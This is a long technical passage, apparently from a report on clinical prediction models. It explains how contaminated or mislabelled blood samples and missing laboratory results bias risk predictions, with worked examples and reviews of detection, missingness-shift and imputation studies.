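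Tube additives produce a different pattern. The tube for a blood count contains potassium EDTA, which stops clotting by binding calcium. If a little gets into the chemistry tube, potassium rises while calcium, magnesium and zinc fall. Alkaline phosphatase can fall too, because the enzyme needs zinc. *Order of draw of blood samples affect potassium results without K-EDTA contamination* cites an experiment in which about 0.3 mmol/L of EDTA raised potassium by 0.6 mmol/L, enough to turn a normal result of 4.8 into a high one of 5.4.

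EDTA contamination is rare overall but can be common among samples with high potassium. Mrazek and colleagues report it in up to 0.02% of all samples. *The Order of Draw during Blood Collection* describes a study that measured EDTA directly in 117 samples with a potassium of at least 6.0 mmol/L and found it in 28. In another study, routine screening by laboratory staff identified only 9 contaminated samples among 289 with high potassium. The difference may partly reflect how well each method detects small amounts of EDTA.

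Heparin, another anticlotting substance, can enter a sample from a catheter that staff have flushed with it. It lengthens the measured clotting time, so the patient can appear to have a bleeding disorder.

### Another patient's blood

Sometimes the blood in a tube is clean but belongs to someone else. This can happen when staff label tubes away from the bedside or pick up the wrong patient's labels. In *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that this affects about 1 in 1,000 samples, but they consider it too low because many cases go unreported.

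When a sample comes from the wrong patient, the errors have no typical direction, because each result is the other patient's value. The results also fit together because they describe a real person, so a check for impossible combinations won't find the mistake unless it also uses information about the patient named on the label. If two patients' tubes were swapped, both receive wrong predictions.

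### Why independent noise is a poor model of contamination

Dekel and colleagues described a contaminated blood sample as one whose results become random noise while the patient's other features stay intact. Diluting a sample does leave features such as age and blood pressure unchanged. But the errors within the sample share a cause, and a model that draws each wrong value independently does not capture this.

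Suppose that A, B and C in the three-test score from the first section all come from one tube, and that dilution lowers each by one standard deviation. The log-odds fall by 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the patient's predicted risk drops from 0.88 to 0.12. If each result instead had an independent, even chance of moving up or down by one standard deviation, all three would fall together only one time in eight. In six of the eight equally likely combinations, the errors would partly or fully cancel.

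Shared errors can also cancel out. The average amount of haemoglobin per red cell is the haemoglobin concentration divided by the red cell count. Dilution lowers both by the same factor, so the average doesn't change. A classifier that relied on this average could tolerate a heavily diluted sample that one using haemoglobin alone could not. Validation tests that corrupt one feature at a time would miss these effects, which is a reason to dilute whole samples instead.

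Modelling contamination as independent noise can also overstate how much information a single result loses. If dilution lowers a patient's measured haemoglobin from 8.0 to 6.9, the result still provides a good deal of information about the patient, whereas a random replacement provides none. A mislabelled tube is closer to the noise model, because another patient's results usually provide little information about this one. However, those results all come from the same person, so they fit together in a way that independent noise would not.

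### Finding diluted blood counts after the fact

Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, looked for diluted samples in the records of the University of Utah and Washington University in St. Louis. Their method compares a suspect blood count with the same patient's previous and next counts, each taken within 48 hours of it. In a diluted sample, haemoglobin, platelets and white cells should all fall together, then recover when staff take the next sample properly.

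Nobody has a large set of samples with proven contamination, so the researchers simulated one. They took 278,447 of these trios from Utah and 945,736 from St. Louis, picked half at random and reduced the counts in the middle sample as dilution would. They labelled the other half clean, although some of those samples probably had real contamination. They then trained a separate model for each institution on the three counts and their changes from one sample to the next. Laboratory dilutions of real blood supported the simulation.

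Experts labelled the test trios by reading patients' charts. Each institution had 1,000 randomly chosen trios and another 1,000 in which the patient received red cells between the middle and last samples. The second set is harder because a transfusion also makes haemoglobin recover.

| Test set | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that experts confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trios, Utah | 0.972 | 0.40 | 0.995 | 81% |
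| Random trios, St. Louis | 0.957 | 0.35 | 0.997 | 81% |
| Trios with a transfusion, Utah | 0.929 | 0.71 | 0.922 | 55% |
| Trios with a transfusion, St. Louis | 0.930 | 0.65 | 0.919 | 53% |

Sensitivity is the share of contaminated samples that the model flags, and specificity is the share of clean samples that it does not flag. The model missed most of the contaminated samples despite excellent AUCs on the random trios. AUC measures ranking across all thresholds, while sensitivity depends on the threshold in use. Maucione and colleagues chose a strict threshold so that at least 80% of flags would be correct. In St. Louis, the reported rates correspond to 13 correct flags, 3 false flags and 24 missed contaminated samples.

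They then ran the models on all the eligible blood counts from 2024 and flagged 2.0% of trios in Utah and 2.3% in St. Louis, 9,767 in total. The hospitals had reported all of these as ordinary results, without a warning comment. The median estimated mixture ratio was 0.13 in Utah and 0.14 in St. Louis, and the highest was 0.66.

Maucione and colleagues conclude that about 2% of inpatient trios are contaminated, but their models missed some cases in the random test sets. If the models missed cases at the same rate over the full year, the real figure would be about 4% to 5%. An earlier expert review by the same group estimated about 4%.

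Other tests from the same blood draw support the contamination flags. In St. Louis, 4,143 blood counts had an estimated mixture ratio of at least 0.10 and a metabolic panel drawn within five minutes of the blood count. In 82% of these cases, the metabolic panel also showed signs of contamination. A single contaminated draw can therefore corrupt most of the features of a classifier that uses both panels.

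Transfusions give some idea of the harm to patients. Maucione and colleagues called a transfusion potentially unnecessary if it met three conditions:

- The model flagged the blood count before it as contaminated.
- Haemoglobin afterwards was above 8 g/dL.
- Haemoglobin afterwards was also higher than in both earlier samples, which helps to exclude patients who were really bleeding.

By this rule, 686 transfusions in Utah (9% of those the researchers could assess) and 1,690 in St. Louis (6%) were potentially unnecessary. They couldn't assess about 40% of the transfusions in their records because those had no matching trio.

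Experts judged 158 of 165 transfusions after flagged samples (96%) to be potentially unnecessary, but this is weaker evidence for the rule than it first appears because it seems to leave out false alarms. The rates in the table imply 305 flags in the two transfusion test sets. Experts confirmed 165 of those samples as contaminated, which is exactly the number of transfusions in the 96% figure, and the remaining flags, nearly half, were false alarms. The two haemoglobin conditions may remove many of them, but the published figures don't show how many. The group's earlier chart review offers some support, with about 8% of transfusions rated potentially unnecessary, but it covered the same test samples. None of these figures shows that a patient was harmed.

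The expert labels are uncertain too. Giving a patient a large amount of fluid dilutes the blood in the body, which can look like contamination in the chart. Shean and colleagues note that expert reviewers did poorly at identifying simulated saline and dextrose contamination.

The main obstacle to using the method in a diagnostic classifier is that it needs the next blood count, which doesn't exist when the doctor wants a prediction. More than half of the blood counts at both institutions also lacked an earlier or later result close enough in time, and this is probably true of most outpatients' counts. Developers could use the method to clean their training data, but the classifier would still receive uncleaned results from new patients. Maucione and colleagues list as future work a real-time version that wouldn't need the next sample.

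### Catching a bad sample before the doctor sees it

Haemolysis is comparatively easy to detect because the released haemoglobin turns the sample red, and many analysers measure the colour automatically. But in a survey of 1,405 European laboratories cited by Mrazek and colleagues, 14% didn't check regularly for haemolysis and similar interference, and 30% relied on looking at the tube.

To detect dilution, many laboratories start with fixed rules that flag implausible results. Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria describe a rule for dextrose contamination in *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* (2024). It flags a sample if glucose is above 44 mmol/L and the anion gap is no more than 15. The anion gap (sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate) usually rises in a diabetic emergency, when acids build up in the blood, but sugar from a drip doesn't raise it. In its evaluation,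 the rule flagged no uncontaminated samples, but it caught only 14 of 43 contaminated samples with glucose above 28 mmol/L, because most of them had glucose below 44 mmol/L.

People checking samples also tend to miss lower levels of contamination. When technologists in St. Louis identified contamination by fluids without dextrose, the median mixture ratio was 0.24. Spies and Farnsworth had found that a ratio of 0.10 was enough to cause significant errors, so most of the samples staff caught had more than twice that proportion of fluid. Shean and colleagues also describe a more elaborate set of rules, with a separate pattern for each fluid. Experts agreed with 92% of its flags, but it flagged only 0.03% to 0.07% of hospital chemistry samples, far below the common estimate that about 1% are contaminated.

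Laboratories can also compare a result with the patient's earlier ones, a method called a delta check. In *Design of an algorithm for the detection of intravenous fluid contamination*, Rios Campillo, Sanz de Pedro and colleagues built a version from substances that infusion fluids don't usually contain, so it works whichever fluid was running. It flags a sample when more than 60% of these substances have dropped by more than 20%. According to Shean and colleagues, it caught about 64% of contaminated samples and wrongly flagged about 5% of clean ones. At a mixture ratio of 0.14, dilution alone can't produce a 20% drop, so the rule would miss the typical case in Maucione and colleagues' data. Delta checks also can't be used for patients who have no recent results.

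Multivariate anomaly detection looks for unusual combinations of results, even when each result is unremarkable on its own. One such model was trained on more than 2.5 million metabolic panels. Experts agreed with 78 of 100 flags, including 58 that the laboratory had missed, but the model detected only 3% of simulated samples with 10% saline. A later system combined several models and was much more sensitive. *Prospective and External Validation of an Ensemble Learning Approach* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.99 on data from the home institution, and 1.00 and 0.98 on outside data. Over a year of live predictions, the system flagged 2.5% of panels, while the laboratory's existing checks identified 0.1%. Shean and colleagues say it isn't clear how many of the extra flags were mild contamination rather than false alarms.

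Detectors of mislabelled tubes check whether two samples are likely to come from the same person. Sürmeli and colleagues trained theirs on blood counts from a German hospital, swapping samples between patients on the same ward to create errors. It performed well on these artificial swaps with only three measurements: the average size of red cells, the variation in their size and the average haemoglobin per cell. These tend to be stable in one person but differ between people. They also change little when saline dilutes a sample, so a detector based on them would probably miss most diluted samples. A hospital would need a separate check for dilution.

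Sürmeli and colleagues left out patients with only one sample and samples taken within 90 days of a transfusion, which changes the mix of red cells. They also swapped about half of the pairs. Real swaps are rare, and when almost every sample is correct, even a small false alarm rate produces many false alarms. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes a detector tested mainly on children's blood counts. At a realistic, low rate of swaps, 1% to 75% of its flags would be right, depending on the threshold and the version of the blood count.

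Real illness can also trigger these detectors. A model by Rosenbaum and Baron reached an AUC of 0.97 on simulated swaps, according to *Clinlabomics*. Lorde and colleagues report that when the same researchers ran a detector live, it flagged 217 samples. The researchers reviewed the records of 23 patients, and most had a medical explanation, such as dialysis, which changes many blood results within hours. Heavy bleeding can also cause a sudden drop in haemoglobin that a delta check might treat as dilution.

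The haemolysis check has the same weakness. In Evans syndrome, the patient's immune system destroys red cells inside the body, so a red sample is a sign of the disease. *The Effect of Hemolysis on Biochemical Tests* reports that only 2% to 3% of haemolysed samples reflect haemolysis in the patient. A laboratory that rejects every red sample will usually be right, but it will keep discarding results from patients whose red cells are breaking down.

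### When a flagged result becomes a missing one

At the St. Louis hospital, a technologist who suspected contamination called the clinical team. If the team agreed, the laboratory withheld the results and put a comment in their place. A classifier then receives a missing result instead of a corrupted one, and staff can draw another sample.

How much this helps depends on the detector. Suppose 1% of 10,000 samples are contaminated, all the patients have earlier results, and the laboratory automatically withholds every sample that Rios Campillo and colleagues' rule flags. At the accuracy that Shean and colleagues report, the rule would flag 64 of the 100 contaminated samples and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. The classifier would lose 559 sets of results, most of them correct, and would still receive 36 contaminated sets without a warning. Asking the clinical team first, as in St. Louis, should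 save some of the correct results, but it takes staff time.

The detector also affects which results are missing. It removes results because of their values, and does so more often in patients whose blood is changing quickly, so those results are missing not at random unless the remaining record explains the change. A delta check could repeatedly remove correct results from patients on dialysis, but would never flag someone with no earlier blood tests. Adopting a new detector or changing its threshold causes a missingness shift even if the patients and the staff's technique stay the same.

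Deleting a contaminated result also discards any useful information left in it. Dilution can only lower a haemoglobin reading, so a contaminated reading of 6.9 still suggests that the true value is at least about 6.9. If the laboratory knew that the mixture ratio was 0.14, it could divide by 0.86 and recover the true value of 8.0. In practice it has to estimate the ratio, and an estimate of 0.10 would give 7.6 instead. Other faults are harder to undo. A mislabelled tube contains nothing useful about the patient named on it, so deleting its result loses nothing.

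Mrazek and colleagues describe a compromise for haemolysed samples, in which the laboratory releases the result with a comment if the error is unlikely to matter clinically. A doctor can read the comment, but a classifier that accepts only numbers will treat the result as if it came from an uncontaminated sample. The laboratory would have to send the warning as a separate coded field, and the developers would have to build the classifier to use it.

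Sometimes the laboratory discovers the error only after the classifier has made its prediction. The software then needs to run again with the corrected blood result to update the predicted risk, and someone needs to tell the doctor. In one analysis that Mrazek and colleagues cite, laboratory staff corrected 0.01% of reported results, and they documented informing the responsible person in only 58% of those cases.

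## Is the missingness random, adversarial or something in between?

The patient in the earlier three-test example has A = 1.5, B = 0.5, C = 0.5 and a risk of 0.88. If one result goes missing, the software fills in the average. An adversary trying to do the most damage would delete A, which lowers the stated risk to 0.27. If the missing result were random, it would be B or C two times out of three, and in those cases the stated risk would fall only to 0.82.

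Worst-case training prepares a classifier for an adversary who knows the correct diagnosis and would delete the results that point to illness in ill patients and to health in healthy ones. When results are missing completely at random, which ones are missing doesn't depend on anything about the patient.

Insurers, machines and doctors cause missing results that are neither random nor adversarial. An insurer's refusal to pay depends on the patient's policy, a machine's breakdown on the hospital and the date, and a doctor's order mostly on the patient's symptoms. A coverage rule could happen to exclude test A for everyone with a certain policy. If the patient above had that policy, they would lose as much as they could to an adversary who can delete one result. But the rule would apply regardless of diagnosis, and patients with other policies would lose nothing.

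Some missing test results do less harm than random loss would, because the doctor's reason for skipping a test is evidence about the patient. These losses fall outside the range between random and adversarial.

### When a missing test is evidence

Suppose 1,000 patients visit a hospital and 100 of them have the disease. Doctors choose whom to test by who looks unwell, without knowing the diagnosis, and end up testing 80% of the patients with the disease and 20% of those without it.

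| | Ill | Healthy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 80 | 180 | 30.8% |
| Not tested | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |

The missingness is informative because the doctor's decision to order the test predicts the disease with an AUC of 0.80, before anyone sees a result. If a random fault had cancelled the same number of tests, which patients lacked a result would predict the disease no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5).

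In real health records, the way tests are ordered can predict outcomes. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) cites a study of common laboratory tests. For many of these tests, the time of the request predicted death within three years better than the result did. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reviews 36 papers on ways to use such information in prediction. Of these, 24 added indicators for missing values or a summary of the measurement process, such as how many times staff had repeated a test.

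A missing value can also be a sign of illness. Catoire and colleagues describe a model that predicts severe brain injury from whether the patient takes anticoagulants, drugs that make bleeding worse. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to say what drugs they take, so the injury is more likely when the answer is missing than when any answer is recorded.

### Two different risks for the same patient

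Catoire and colleagues use this example to separate two quantities that a model might estimate. Write Y for the disease, X_obs for the results the patient has, and M for the missingness pattern:

- Values-only risk = P(Y | X_obs)
- Pattern-based risk = P(Y | X_obs, M)

For a head-injury patient who can't answer, the values-only risk (also called "Missingness-Unconditional") is the rate of brain injury among all patients, P(injury). The pattern-based risk ("Missingness-Conditional") is the rate among patients who couldn't answer, P(injury | answer missing), which is higher.

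In the hospital above, an untested patient about whom nothing else is known has a values-only risk of 10% and a pattern-based risk of 2.7%. Both figures are correct, but the first is the rate of illness among all patients and the second is the rate among untested patients.

The distinction also matters for patients with complete results. Suppose the test is positive in 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, regardless of whether a doctor would have chosen to test them. If the hospital tested all 1,000 patients, 60 ill and 180 healthy people would test positive, so the values-only risk after a positive result is 25%. Among the patients doctors actually tested, 48 ill and 36 healthy people test positive, so the pattern-based risk is 57%.

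The two risks are equal when the pattern gives no further information about the disease once the available results are known, that is, when P(Y | X_obs, M) = P(Y | X_obs) for every pattern that occurs. A random breakdown meets this condition, and so does a rule that depends only on age, if age is a feature recorded for every patient. The hospital above doesn't meet it, even though its results are missing at random in the training records, where the diagnosis counts as observed.

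Developers can learn the pattern-based risk without knowing why results are missing. They know each training patient's pattern, so they can group patients who have the same pattern and the same available results, then count how many are ill. Among untested patients, 20 out of 740 are ill. The count is right whether the doctors were careful, the machine was broken or the insurer refused to pay. This method requires enough training patients with each pattern, known diagnoses and a model flexible enough to fit the differences between patterns.

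The values-only risk is harder to learn because it can depend on results nobody saw. For a patient whose test came back positive, it equals

P(ill and tested | positive) + P(ill and not tested | positive)

where "positive" includes untested people who would have been positive. The training data contain no such people, so the developers need an assumption to estimate the second term. Multiple imputation supplies one. According to Catoire and colleagues, it can recover the values-only risk even when missingness depends on the diagnosis, as long as it doesn't also depend on the missing value itself. The developers must also use only patients with a known diagnosis and fit suitable models.

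### Simulated patients and trauma patients

Catoire and colleagues tested these claims on simulated data with a numerical outcome and two predictors, one of which was sometimes missing. In each of five scenarios, they raised the share of missing values from 0 to 70% in steps of 0.1 percentage points. At each step they trained models on 1,000 simulated patients and tested them on another 1,000. The methods that used the missingness pattern included pattern submodels, which fit a separate model for each pattern, and multiple imputation with missing indicators.

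| Missingness depends on | Do the two targets agree? | Methods using the pattern | Multiple imputation without indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Close to the best possible | Close to the best possible |
| The other predictor | Yes | Close to the best possible | Close to the best possible |
| The missing value | Only for complete patients | Close to the pattern-based optimum | Missed both targets |
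| The missing value and the outcome | No | Close to the pattern-based optimum | Missed both targets |
| The outcome | No | Close to the pattern-based optimum | Close to the values-only optimum |

Wherever the two targets differed, the best pattern-based prediction had the lower error, as the theory predicts, because it uses more information. However, Catoire and colleagues always used the same missingness mechanism in the training and test data, so they didn't test missingness shift. They also didn't test calibration.

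They also applied three methods to 678 adults who arrived at a trauma centre in Bordeaux between 2017 and 2019 after high-speed accidents. The models predicted severe injury from age, altered mental status, a clotting disorder and low blood oxygen. Of the 678 patients, 147 (21.7%) had a severe injury, and all four features were available for 424.

Missingness was clearly informative in the Bordeaux data. The feature for whether a patient needed extra oxygen was missing for 32.7% of severely injured patients and 13.7% of the others. By these counts, 40% of the patients with a missing value were severely injured, compared with 18% of those with a recorded value. The pattern was the reverse in the US national survey of emergency departments, where staff recorded oxygen levels more often for sicker patients. The two groups of patients are very different, and needing extra oxygen is not the same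 measurement as an oxygen level. Still, a model that learned what a missing oxygen value meant in one setting could be badly wrong in the other.

The comparison of methods used the Brier score, for which lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome (1 for severe injury, 0 otherwise).

| Method | All 678 patients | 424 complete patients | 93 patients missing only the oxygen feature |
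|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern submodels | 0.165 | 0.129 | 0.227 |
| Multiple imputation | 0.228 | 0.229 | 0.242 |
| Multiple imputation with indicators | 0.299 | 0.298 | 0.242 |

Catoire and colleagues interpret the pattern submodels' better performance as a sign that the missingness pattern carried predictive information. The missingness rates support this, but the Brier scores are weak evidence for it. Predicting the average risk of 21.7% for every patient would give a Brier score of about 0.170. The pattern submodels scored only slightly better than that, and both versions of multiple imputation scored much worse. Catoire and colleagues attribute the poor result with indicators to an overly simple model that lacked interactions between the indicators and the other features. But even a simple logistic regression can learn the average risk, so something else probably went wrong with the imputation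 models. Most of the submodels' advantage also came from patients with complete data, who needed no imputation at prediction time.

The submodels did worse than multiple imputation on most of the rare patterns. For the 15 patients missing both the oxygen and clotting features, the submodels scored 0.343 and multiple imputation scored 0.236. Fifteen patients are too few to fit a reliable model, so a pattern-based risk that is learnable in theory may still be impossible to learn from a small dataset.

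### When an insurer changes what a missing test means

A pattern-based model is correct only while a missing result keeps the same relationship to disease. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) defines missingness shift as a change in the missingness mechanism with no change in P(X, Y), the joint distribution of true results and disease.

Suppose a new clinic installs the model from the hospital above. Its 1,000 patients have the same disease rate, and its doctors have the same habits. But half of the patients have insurance that doesn't cover the test, so they never get tested. Coverage is unrelated to illness.

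| Patients at the new clinic | Ill | Healthy | True risk | Model's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not covered | 50 | 450 | 10% | 2.7% |
| Covered, doctor didn't order the test | 10 | 360 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| All untested patients | 60 | 810 | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| Covered and tested, before the result | 40 | 90 | 30.8% | 30.8% |

The model predicts about 24 ill people among the 870 untested patients, but 60 are ill. For patients without coverage, it understates the risk by a factor of almost four, because it treats an insurer's refusal as if a doctor had examined the patient and seen no cause for concern. The predictions for tested patients remain correct, so checking only those patients would not reveal the problem. Discrimination is also worse at the clinic, where whether a patient was tested predicts the disease with an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.80 at the hospital.

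A model that gave the values-only risk would show 10% for every untested patient at both sites. Catoire and colleagues point out that missingness shift doesn't affect a sound values-only prediction, and the 10% is indeed the same at both sites. But the prediction is still poorly calibrated for untested patients, whose true rates are only 2.7% and 6.9%.

### When doctors learn what the model uses

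Using a model can change which results are missing. Groenwold describes a model of cardiovascular risk built from family doctors' records, in which many patients have no cholesterol result, probably because their doctor thought the risk was low. A missing result therefore suggests a good prognosis. Once doctors learn that the model uses cholesterol, they may start measuring it in patients they would not have tested before. The patients who still have no result are then a different group, and the old association no longer holds.

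Groenwold expects a model's effect on doctors' habits to depend partly on how the model is presented to them. If software runs in the background and flags high-risk patients, doctors may never learn which features it uses, and their habits may not change. A paper score chart lists the features, so doctors who use one will probably change their habits.

To show the effect, Groenwold simulated 20,000 people with one measurable predictor and one unrecorded predictor. About 34% had the disease. The measurable predictor was missing for about half of the people, mostly those at low risk. Groenwold trained several models on these data and applied them to another 20,000 people under four missingness mechanisms. The table compares a model that fills gaps with zero and adds a missing indicator with one that uses multiple imputation. The error is the average predicted risk minus the true risk, in percentage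 points.

| Predictor in the new data | AUC, indicator | Error, indicator | AUC, multiple imputation | Error, multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing as in training | 0.699 | −0.4 | 0.622 | −0.5 |
| Measured in everyone | 0.663 | +10.4 | 0.663 | −4.2 |
| Missing in a random half | 0.541 | −2.4 | 0.663 | −4.3 |
| Missing in everyone | 0.500 | −15.1 | not applicable | not applicable |

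When the missingness mechanism was unchanged, the indicator model, with half the results missing, outperformed a reference model trained and tested on complete data (AUC 0.663). Missingness depended partly on the unrecorded predictor, so the indicator gave the model some information about it.

The advantage disappeared when the missingness mechanism changed. When everyone had a result, the indicator model overestimated risk by about 10 percentage points on average, although its AUC matched the reference model's. In its training data, the people with results were those whom doctors had reason to measure, and the model applied the same association to everyone. When nobody had a result, it gave everyone the low risk of an unmeasured person.

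Multiple imputation appears to cope much better with random loss, but this comparison overstates its advantage. Groenwold's imputation used the outcome, and the methods section describes handling missing values in the new data the same way as in training. That would explain why the AUC stayed at 0.663 with half the values missing. A doctor with a new patient doesn't know the outcome, so multiple imputation would do worse in practice than it did here.

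Groenwold also tested a model trained only on people with a result. Its error was the same +10.4 points when everyone had a result. Such a model learns the risk among people whom doctors chose to test, which is the pattern-based risk for complete patients. The missingness pattern therefore affects the model even if developers drop incomplete patients and add no indicators.

### Weekday models and weekend patients

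The evidence so far on changing mechanisms comes from simulation and arithmetic. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, looked instead for a natural change in hospital practice. They use "clinical presence" for the process that determines when staff record information and which tests they do. A clinical presence shift is a change in that process while the patients and their outcomes stay the same, so it covers the timing of tests as well as missing results. They list medical training, policy and insurance incentives among the reasons the process differs between places.

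Jeanselme and colleagues used data from 31,692 intensive care patients at one Boston hospital, with 21 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours. Their models predicted survival after that first day, so the task was prognosis, not diagnosis. Patients who arrived at the weekend and did well had fewer distinct tests than similar weekday patients, perhaps because fewer doctors and laboratory staff were available. The researchers trained one version of each model on weekday patients and another on an equal number of weekend patients, then tested both on the same weekend patients. The "transfer loss" is the absolute difference between the two versions in the C-index, a measure of discrimination for survival models. A small loss means that the model transferred well from weekday to weekend patients.

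A network that used only the test values was less portable, losing 0.016 overall, than the same kind of network with the time since the last test and indicators for missing values, which lost 0.011. A third network, DeepJoint, also lost 0.011. It is trained to predict when the next tests will happen and which ones staff will do, as well as how long the patient will survive. Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring clinical presence reduces both accuracy and portability.

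The result is a reason not to assume that a model without indicators is safer, but it isn't conclusive. The losses differed by 0.005, less than their standard deviations of 0.009 to 0.012. GRU-D, another network that used missing indicators, had the largest overall loss, at 0.020. Weekend patients also tend to have worse outcomes than weekday patients, so more than the testing process may have changed. The transfer loss measures discrimination, whereas the worst damage in the insurance example is to calibration.

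The change from weekday to weekend is also fairly mild. Jeanselme and colleagues justify DeepJoint with a theorem about extremely small changes in the recorded data, and acknowledge that real differences between medical settings are probably larger. An insurer that stops covering a test for half of a clinic's patients causes a much larger change.

### Which shifts a developer can correct

Zhou and colleagues show that some shifts need no correction. Suppose the model's input marks which results are missing, and missingness depends only on chance or on features recorded for every patient. Then P(Y | X_obs, M) is the same at both sites, and so is the best possible prediction. A clinic whose machine breaks down twice as often can keep the same model, as long as the training data included enough patients with each pattern of missing results. This result doesn't cover the insurance example, because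 doctors there order tests partly because of signs of illness that the model doesn't have.

Correction is necessary when the software can't distinguish a missing value from a true zero. Zhou and colleagues worked with a healthcare provider that had tested 121,329 adults for COVID-19 and recorded only 40.5% of them as vaccinated. Public health data put the region's actual rate between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a mass vaccination site, and the provider had no record of it. If the provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly without any change in the patients.

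In the worst case, such a change can make a model useless. For example, two features may carry the same information, but the first is almost always missing in training, so a linear model puts nearly all its weight on the second. If the second is almost always missing at the new site, the model multiplies that large weight by zero for nearly everyone and predicts no better than the average outcome would.

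Zhou and colleagues' correction needs no diagnoses from the new site. It assumes that each feature goes missing independently and at random, at a fixed rate for each site. The developers compare how often the feature is nonzero at the two sites:

extra missing share = 1 − (nonzero share at the new site ÷ nonzero share in training)

If a feature is nonzero in 60% of training records and 45% of new ones, the extra missing share is 1 − 0.45/0.60 = 25%. Developers can delete a random 25% of the nonzero training values, so that the training data resemble the new site's, and then retrain the model. They don't need to know how many values were already missing. This doesn't work when the new site is missing fewer values than the training data, but for linear models Zhou and colleagues derive a formula that works in both directions.

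The correction works when the assumptions hold. In a simulation of the two matching features, an uncorrected linear model had a squared error 1.26 times the variance of the outcome, which is worse than always predicting the average. The correction reduced this to 0.19, close to the 0.18 of a model trained on labelled data from the new site.

It made predictions worse on real hospital records. Zhou and colleagues predicted death within 48 hours at two intensive care hospitals, training on one and testing on the other. The table gives the AUCs of linear models.

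| Training and test hospitals | No correction | Formula | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on hospital 2, tested on hospital 1 | 0.593 | 0.540 | 0.555 |
| Trained on hospital 1, tested on hospital 2 | 0.576 | 0.556 | 0.511 |

Zhou and colleagues say that the two hospitals probably differ in their patients as well as in what they record, and that doctors may choose tests based on a patient's condition. Either would break the assumptions. Their method doesn't handle test ordering that depends on the patient, which they leave to future work, so it can't repair the model in the insurance example.

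Later methods try to prepare a model for missingness mechanisms it wasn't trained on. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023) introduces StableMiss, which came closer to the best possible predictions than its nearest rival, NeuMiss, when missingness rates changed in simulated data. When the rates stayed the same, NeuMiss was slightly better in two of the four settings. In all four, values were missing either completely at random or at random, so the results don't show how StableMiss would perform when a doctor's suspicion affects which results are missing. *MIRRAMS* (2025) makes no assumption about the mechanism, but it relies on simulated missingness during training, and its performance can suffer if that missingness differs too much from what occurs at the new site.

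### Choosing which risk to show

While testing practice is stable, there is a strong case for using absence as evidence. The pattern-based risk is at least as accurate in theory, and developers can estimate it without guessing why results are missing. Models that avoid using absence lose the information it carries. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) describes models trained to rely less on features that are often missing. It reports that they may do worse than missing indicators when absence is informative, and that a change in missingness after training can harm them too.

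The case for the values-only risk assumes that patients and disease are the same at the new site and that the developers estimated the values-only risk correctly, which dropping incomplete patients doesn't achieve. The change in missingness must also be large enough to outweigh the lost information. In the insurance example, the pattern-based model gives every untested patient a risk of 2.7%, and the values-only model gives them 10%. The pattern-based model has the lower squared error among those patients until insurers refuse the test to about 43% of the clinic's patients. Including tested patients would favour it further, because its predictions for them are still correct.

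Squared error doesn't measure the harm of a missed diagnosis, however. Suppose the clinic refers everyone with a predicted risk above 5%. Using the pattern-based model, it refers none of the 870 untested patients and misses all 60 who are ill. Using the values-only model, it refers all 870, including 810 healthy people. Which outcome is worse depends on the disease and on what the referral involves.

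The clinic could avoid much of this trade-off by recording why each test is missing. If the software had this information, it could assign a risk of 10% to patients who lacked coverage and keep 2.7% for those whose doctor chose not to test. The clinic would then refer 500 untested patients, find 50 of the 60 who are ill and spare 360 healthy people a referral. But the training hospital had no patients without coverage, so the 10% rests on the assumption that coverage is unrelated to illness. If people with poor coverage also tend to be sicker, their true risk is higher, and the clinic would need its own patients' diagnoses to measure the difference.

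## What can a model do when a result is absent?

Suppose a broken machine loses the result of test A for the patient in the three-test example, who has B = 0.5 and C = 0.5. Because the machine caused the loss, A's absence carries no information about the disease. Suppose also that A, B and C follow a joint normal distribution (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of them). Blood test results often rise and fall together, so assume that each pair has a correlation of 0.6.

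Under these assumptions, about 45 in 100 patients with B = 0.5, C = 0.5 and an unknown A are ill. The best risk estimate any method could give for this patient is therefore 0.45, though the complete panel would have given 0.88.

### Filling the gap with one number

The simplest repair is average filling, in which the hospital stores each test's average and inserts it wherever that test's result is missing. For this patient it gives 0.27, because it ignores the evidence in B and C. Both are above average, so A probably is too. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, note that the method works only for the average individual.

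Developers still choose median imputation because it is easy to run. *Predicting venous thromboembolism among hospitalized adults*, a protocol for a model that will calculate the risk of blood clots in real time, specifies filling missing numbers with the median. The developers accept that multiple imputation may be more accurate on past records, but it would probably need additional models running alongside the main one. They plan to compare the two methods.

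Regression imputation, also called deterministic imputation, estimates the missing result from the available ones. The developers take training patients who have all three tests and fit an equation that predicts A from B and C. With correlations of 0.6, that equation is:

expected A = 0.375 × (B + C)

The patient's expected A is 0.375, so the log-odds are −2 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.25 and the risk is 0.44.

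The software needs a separate equation for each combination of missing results that the hospital wants it to handle. If B is also missing, for example, the software can't use the equation above and has to estimate A from C alone, as 0.6 × C. The hospital can store all of these equations, but if the results are normally distributed, the software can calculate each one when needed from every test's average and variance and the covariance of each pair of tests. For ten tests, this means storing 65 numbers to cover all 1,024 combinations of present and missing results.

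The method assumes that A has the same relationship to B and C in patients who lack A as in patients who have it. That holds when A is missing because a machine broke. If doctors skip A in patients who look well, 0.375 is too high for those patients.

### Averaging over what A might have been

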